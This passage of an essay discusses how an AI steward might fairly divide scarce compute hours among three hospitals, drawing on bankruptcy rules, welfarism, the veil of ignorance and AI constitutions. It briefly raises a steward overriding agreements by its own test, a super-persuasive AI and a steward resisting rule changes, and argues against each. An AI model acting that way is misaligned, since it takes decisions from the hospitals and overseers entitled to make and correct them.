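However, an agreement may only reflect who bargained better. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so C might have won its favourite clause simply because it had the best agent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian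 had approved the deal.

A defender can reply that a steward that overrides bad agreements needs its own test for identifying them, and the hospitals never agreed to that test. The steward can instead report a suspicious clause to someone with the power to cancel it, such as a court. This is a good reply as long as the steward didn't help negotiate the clause.

Often, though, the promises include no rule for a shortage, because the people who wrote them never considered the possibility. Insolvency law could supply a rule. Its most prominent principle, according to *Fairness in Bankruptcies*, is to pay creditors in proportion to their claims. But the hospitals aren't creditors of a failed firm, so somebody has to decide whether the two cases are similar enough to use the same rule.

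### The rule most people judge fair

If the contracts don't specify a rule, the steward could follow public opinion. The claimants have to live with the rule, and none of them has authority on fairness that the others must accept, so the judgment most people share seems the least presumptuous choice. In most of the experiments described earlier, the majority favored proportional division.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, objects that strong public support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't make it just. The Swiss respondents who gave women less for the same work show that people can support discrimination in pay. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, make the same point about AI models that researchers grade by how closely they match human opinion, since what people believe doesn't establish what they ought to believe.

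Opinions about fairness also depend on what people have just thought about. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked participants to choose the most appropriate measure of fairness for a model that an employment agency used to allocate places on a job-coaching programme. The model gave places to 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers, a gap of 21 percentage points. Among those who would find work through the programme, the figures were 78% and 69%, a gap of 9 points. Participants who received guidance on how much each group benefited, and on what might justify a difference, chose different measures from those who received none.

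Neuman proposes treating people's preferences as evidence about the right values, but not as the final standard. The steward could ask people for their preferences after they had considered the consequences, and reject any answer that treated equal claims unequally. That would deal with the most obvious prejudice, but someone would still have to write the guidance and set the limits. That person would be shaping public opinion, so their authority couldn't come from it.

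### The rule with the best axioms

Economists have mostly worked on a third approach, which rests on three premises:

1. People who disagree about 400 hours may still agree on general principles, such as equal treatment of equal claims.
2. Mathematicians can prove which rules obey those principles.
3. Anyone who accepts the principles is then committed to one of the rules that obey them.

The steward can't choose a rule by counting the axioms it satisfies, because anyone can invent another axiom. It has to judge which axioms are most defensible, and the hospitals disagree about that. Moulin's theorem narrows the choice to the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules, but hospitals A and C would disagree about the axiom needed to decide among them. A hospital can also accept a principle, see the award it produces, and reasonably decide that the principle was wrong.

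A defender of axioms can accept this. Neuman recalls John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. With axioms, people have to apply their reasons consistently as they make those adjustments. If A rejects self-duality because the first hours matter most, it also has to reject it in a shortage where A holds the largest claim. This won't always produce agreement, but it exposes arguments that a hospital uses only when they help it.

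### Welfare instead of claims

A welfarist would ignore the claims, because on this view honouring a claim matters only because it makes people better off. If the steward knows what each hour would achieve, it can send the hours wherever they do the most good. The earlier objection was that nobody could then rely on a promise. It is also surprisingly hard to say which division is best for welfare, even in a simple model.

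In *Bankruptcy Problems with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Gallice (2018) assumes that a claimant's welfare is its award plus a feeling of gain or loss relative to a reference point. He also assumes that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If every claimant's reference point is its full claim, total welfare is highest when the losses fall on as few claimants as possible. A steward achieves this by filling the smallest claims first, which gives the hospitals 100, 200 and 100 of the 400 hours.

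In one of Gallice's examples, someone who loses x units suffers 3√x in disappointment. The table shows the three hospitals' total disappointment under that formula.

| Rule | 400 hours | 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest claims first | 42.4 | 82.0 |
| Equal awards | 58.0 | 97.8 |
| Proportional | 71.8 | 101.6 |
| Talmud | 73.2 | 99.8 |
| Equal losses | 73.5 | 103.5 |

Gallice proves that the equal awards rule always beats the proportional rule when claims differ, that the proportional rule always beats the equal losses rule, and that no rule beats meeting the smallest claims first. The ranking of the Talmud rule and the proportional rule reverses as the shortage gets worse.

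The winner is hard to defend. Meeting A's and C's claims in full and giving B nothing would score just as well with 400 hours, since one hospital would again bear the whole loss. If two hospitals had identical claims, the steward might use a lottery to decide which one gets its full claim and which gets nothing. The scores also don't measure what the hours are for, so they would be the same if A were running a trivial project and C were saving lives.

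A welfarist can answer that people don't have to compare their awards with their full claims. If they expected nothing, equal awards would be best both for total welfare and for the worst-off claimant. If everyone confidently expects one of the four standard rules, applying that rule produces the highest total welfare, because nobody feels a loss. A steward that cares about total welfare therefore has a reason to announce a rule and keep to it, though the result doesn't show which rule to announce. A steward that cares only about the worst-off claimant doesn't always have this reason, because breaking its word might help that claimant.

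According to *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, studies suggest that observers are highly suspicious of decision-makers who defend hard trade-offs on utilitarian grounds. Observers accept an uncomfortable compromise more readily if they can see it from an impartial standpoint.

### Choosing before anyone knows their claim

In Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the best-known impartial standpoint, people choose the principles for their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. If the hospitals voted on a rule today, A and B would outvote C and choose equal awards over proportional shares. Behind the veil, no hospital would know whether it was A, B or C, so none could choose a rule to suit itself.

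That removes the bias but may not remove the disagreement. A chooser with an equal chance of being each hospital can expect 133⅓ hours under every rule, because every rule hands out the same 400 hours. The economist John Harsanyi argued, as Neuman explains, that a chooser who maximises expected welfare ends up a utilitarian. Rawls thought the parties would protect the worst-off. But the original dispute then becomes a dispute about what to measure, because the worst-off hospital does best under equal awards if we count the hours it receives, under proportional shares if we count the fraction of its claim that is met, and under equal losses if we count the hours it loses.

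In practice, people can choose a rule behind a partial veil of ignorance. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* calls it a key insight of political economy that people should ideally choose decision rules before they know which outcomes they prefer. When the hospitals signed their contracts, C probably knew it would have the largest claim, but nobody knew how bad a shortage might be. A's preference between the proportional rule and the Talmud rule depends on the size of the shortage, so choosing between those two would have been less partisan before the equipment failed. Choosing early between equal awards and equal losses would not have been less partisan, because A prefers equal awards in every shortage.

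Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the idea on 2,508 people in five studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some players had much better fields than others. The other three players were bots, but participants knew this beforehand in only one study. An AI assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or maximize the number of trees harvested by helping those with the best. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before they knew their own field, and the others chose afterwards.

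In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil as outside it. The fifth study found no significant effect. It labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their results, so people may need a description in words before they think about fairness.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had first chosen to help the worst-placed, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept that choice when it would leave them worse off, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil made no such difference among people who had first chosen the largest harvest. When that choice no longer suited them, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, as did 33% of the others. The second choice was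 hypothetical, so it didn't test whether people would really give up money.

Attitudes to risk explained little of this. In the first study they accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51%. Yet participants who knew that the other players were bots still favoured the worst-placed player more often behind the veil, which is hard to explain as fairness to other people.

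For the hospitals, these studies support the procedure more than any particular rule. The participants had no claims, all lived in the United Kingdom, and could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues want to test mixed principles that guarantee a minimum, because earlier experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer found these popular.

Deck and colleagues repeated the Frohlich and Oppenheimer experiment with groups of AI agents. Like people, the agents mostly favoured maximising total income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, but they agreed on it much more uniformly. Their judgments also depended on the model used and on the language of the agents' personal descriptions. Neuman suggests that a language model might approximate an impartial chooser because it draws on many people's viewpoints and has no social position of its own. He also warns that training can produce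 a single moderate answer that conceals disagreement. A steward could consult a panel of AI agents for arguments, but whoever configured the panel would partly control its verdict.

A single choice behind the veil of ignorance also wouldn't cover every AI that divides resources. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel expects people to choose different principles for AI sold to consumers and for AI built into health care or welfare. He thinks concern for the worst-off might become stronger for advanced AI.

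### Guaranteed minimums and averages

A guaranteed minimum is also the most promising compromise between A and the supporters of proportional shares. The steward grants each hospital up to a fixed number of hours, L, and divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. The English Premier League similarly pays every club an equal share of its broadcasting revenue, plus payments for performance.

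With a minimum of 50 hours each, the three claimants first receive 150 of the 400 hours. The other 250 hours cover five ninths of their remaining claims of 50, 150 and 250, so A gets about 78 hours in total, B 133 and C 189. Compared with proportional shares, A gains about 11 hours, C loses the same amount, and B's award is unchanged. If only 200 hours are available, the awards are about 56, 67 and 78, and A gets about 22 hours more than under proportional shares.

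*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* proves that only these rules satisfy two conditions together. The first is that everyone gets at least the minimum or their full claim, as far as supply allows. The second is that claimants above the minimum can't gain by shifting parts of their claims among themselves. If C transfers 50 hours of its claim to A, the two together still get 266⅔ of the 400 hours. But a claimant can gain by splitting into several, because each new claimant adds another minimum. If C split into three equal units, its total would rise from 189 to 214.

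The steward has to fix L in advance as a number of hours. An older rule sets L at the smallest claim, which requires no outside judgment, but the remaining awards can change when someone leaves with their share. With 400 hours, this rule gives A 100, B 133⅓ and C 166⅔. If A then leaves with its 100, the smallest remaining claim is 200, which is more than half of the 300 hours left, so B and C get 150 each and C loses 16⅔ hours to B. With L fixed at 100, B and C would keep their original awards.

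Averaging two rules looks simpler, and it costs more. Half equal awards and half proportional shares gives about 83, 142 and 175 of the 400 hours. If C leaves with its 175, the same average gives A 87½ instead of 83⅓. The paper notes that no mixture of these two rules is consistent for larger groups unless it is one of the two rules itself. Here is how the compromises compare:

| Compromise | 400 hours | Consistent | Composition down | Composition up | Scale invariant | Self-dual |
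|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 50, then proportional | 78, 133, 189 | Yes | Yes | Only if the steward pays the minimum once | No | No |
| Smallest claim as minimum, then proportional | 100, 133, 167 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average of equal awards and proportional | 83, 142, 175 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Average of equal awards and equal losses | 67, 142, 192 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

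All four rules treat equal claims equally and never reduce an award when supply grows. A's and C's rules are duals of each other, so their average is self-dual, but that average is a poor choice for a steward that may have to revise its awards.

Hospital C could ask for a minimum loss for every hospital instead of a guaranteed minimum award. The steward would first subtract 50 hours from each claim and then divide the 400 hours in proportion to what remained, giving awards of about 44, 133 and 222 hours. A guaranteed minimum award therefore needs a reason, such as essential work that every hospital has to do. The hospitals would also have to agree on its size, because raising L from 0 to 150 hours moves the division from proportional shares to equal awards.

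### What AI companies and policy researchers propose

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude uses a similar order but applies it less strictly. It allows users to have different authority, so one might be in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. That would suit an agent working for Hospital A, but a steward has to represent all three hospitals.

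These rankings help settle who may choose the division rule. If the cluster's owner has that authority, the steward should follow the owner's rule within the limits the company sets. But if the three hospitals share the authority equally, a ranking of instructions can't break the tie between A and C.

Asking people to rate such principles one at a time may not help much. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles from two AI constitutions produced by different methods. Participants who judged the principles individually showed no significant preference for either set. Factual accuracy mattered when they compared whole constitutions, but the principle about it ranked only tenth out of 20 when judged on its own. The hospitals would probably learn more by asking people to compare complete divisions at several levels of supply.

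Bostrom and colleagues consider how to divide something much larger, the wealth that machines far more capable than people might create. They don't choose a rule, but they list properties any arrangement should have. Everyone alive during the transition to such machines should share in the benefits, because everyone bears the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. The arrangement should also provide enough continuity to prevent wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated or changing hands at random.

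Their most distinctive proposal is a guaranteed minimum income that would cost very little relative to the wealth available. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it could pay everybody $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state could transform the lives of the poor with 0.1% of its income, so whether it gives 0.1% or 10% matters less than whether it gives anything. They also argue that people are now behind a partial veil of ignorance, since nobody knows who will build advanced AI first. Most people would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to share some of the gains, much as they benefit from insurance.

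This argument depends on abundance. Five percent of the hospitals' 200 hours is 10 hours, which is unlikely to cover anyone's essential work. A floor also doesn't determine how to divide the other 95%, and the owners of that share may have conflicting claims to it.

### Publishing, appealing and changing the rule

Whichever rule the steward uses, it should publish that rule before a shortage, so that claimants can plan around it and the steward can't choose a rule after seeing who would benefit. It should also give each hospital the recorded claims, the supply and the formula, so that the hospital can check its award. If the steward discounts a claim or gives someone priority, it owes the hospitals a reason they can dispute.

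Publication is not enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that justice requires procedures, accountability and remedies as well as ethical principles in a manual. A hospital with a complaint needs someone other than the steward to hear it, with the power to correct the award.

Some appeals will concern facts. Suppose Hospital B proves that it was promised 250 hours, not 200. Proportional awards from the 400 hours then become about 62 for A, 154 for B and 185 for C, so A loses about 5 hours and C about 15. If A and C have already used those hours, the steward can't reassign them. The steward could hold back a small reserve until a published appeals deadline and then divide it too.

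An appeal against the rule itself is different, because everyone now knows who would gain from a change. The appeal should go to whoever had the authority to choose the rule, and any new rule should normally apply only to later shortages. This restores some uncertainty about who will gain, though not much if the same hospitals have the same claims every year. In a permanent shortage, a fixed review date would at least let the losing hospital get a review without waiting for the winners to agree.

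People must also be able to change a rule that the steward considers correct. Bostrom and colleagues want governance that can adapt its principles to new circumstances, and a steward that resisted every revision would prevent that. The power to change the rule needs limits too, since a cluster owner who favours one hospital could otherwise rewrite the rule whenever supply falls. Requiring advance notice and the consent of more than one party would make this harder. The steward can explain how a proposed change would affect each award, but it shouldn't campaign for the outcome, especially if it is much more persuasive than the people deciding.
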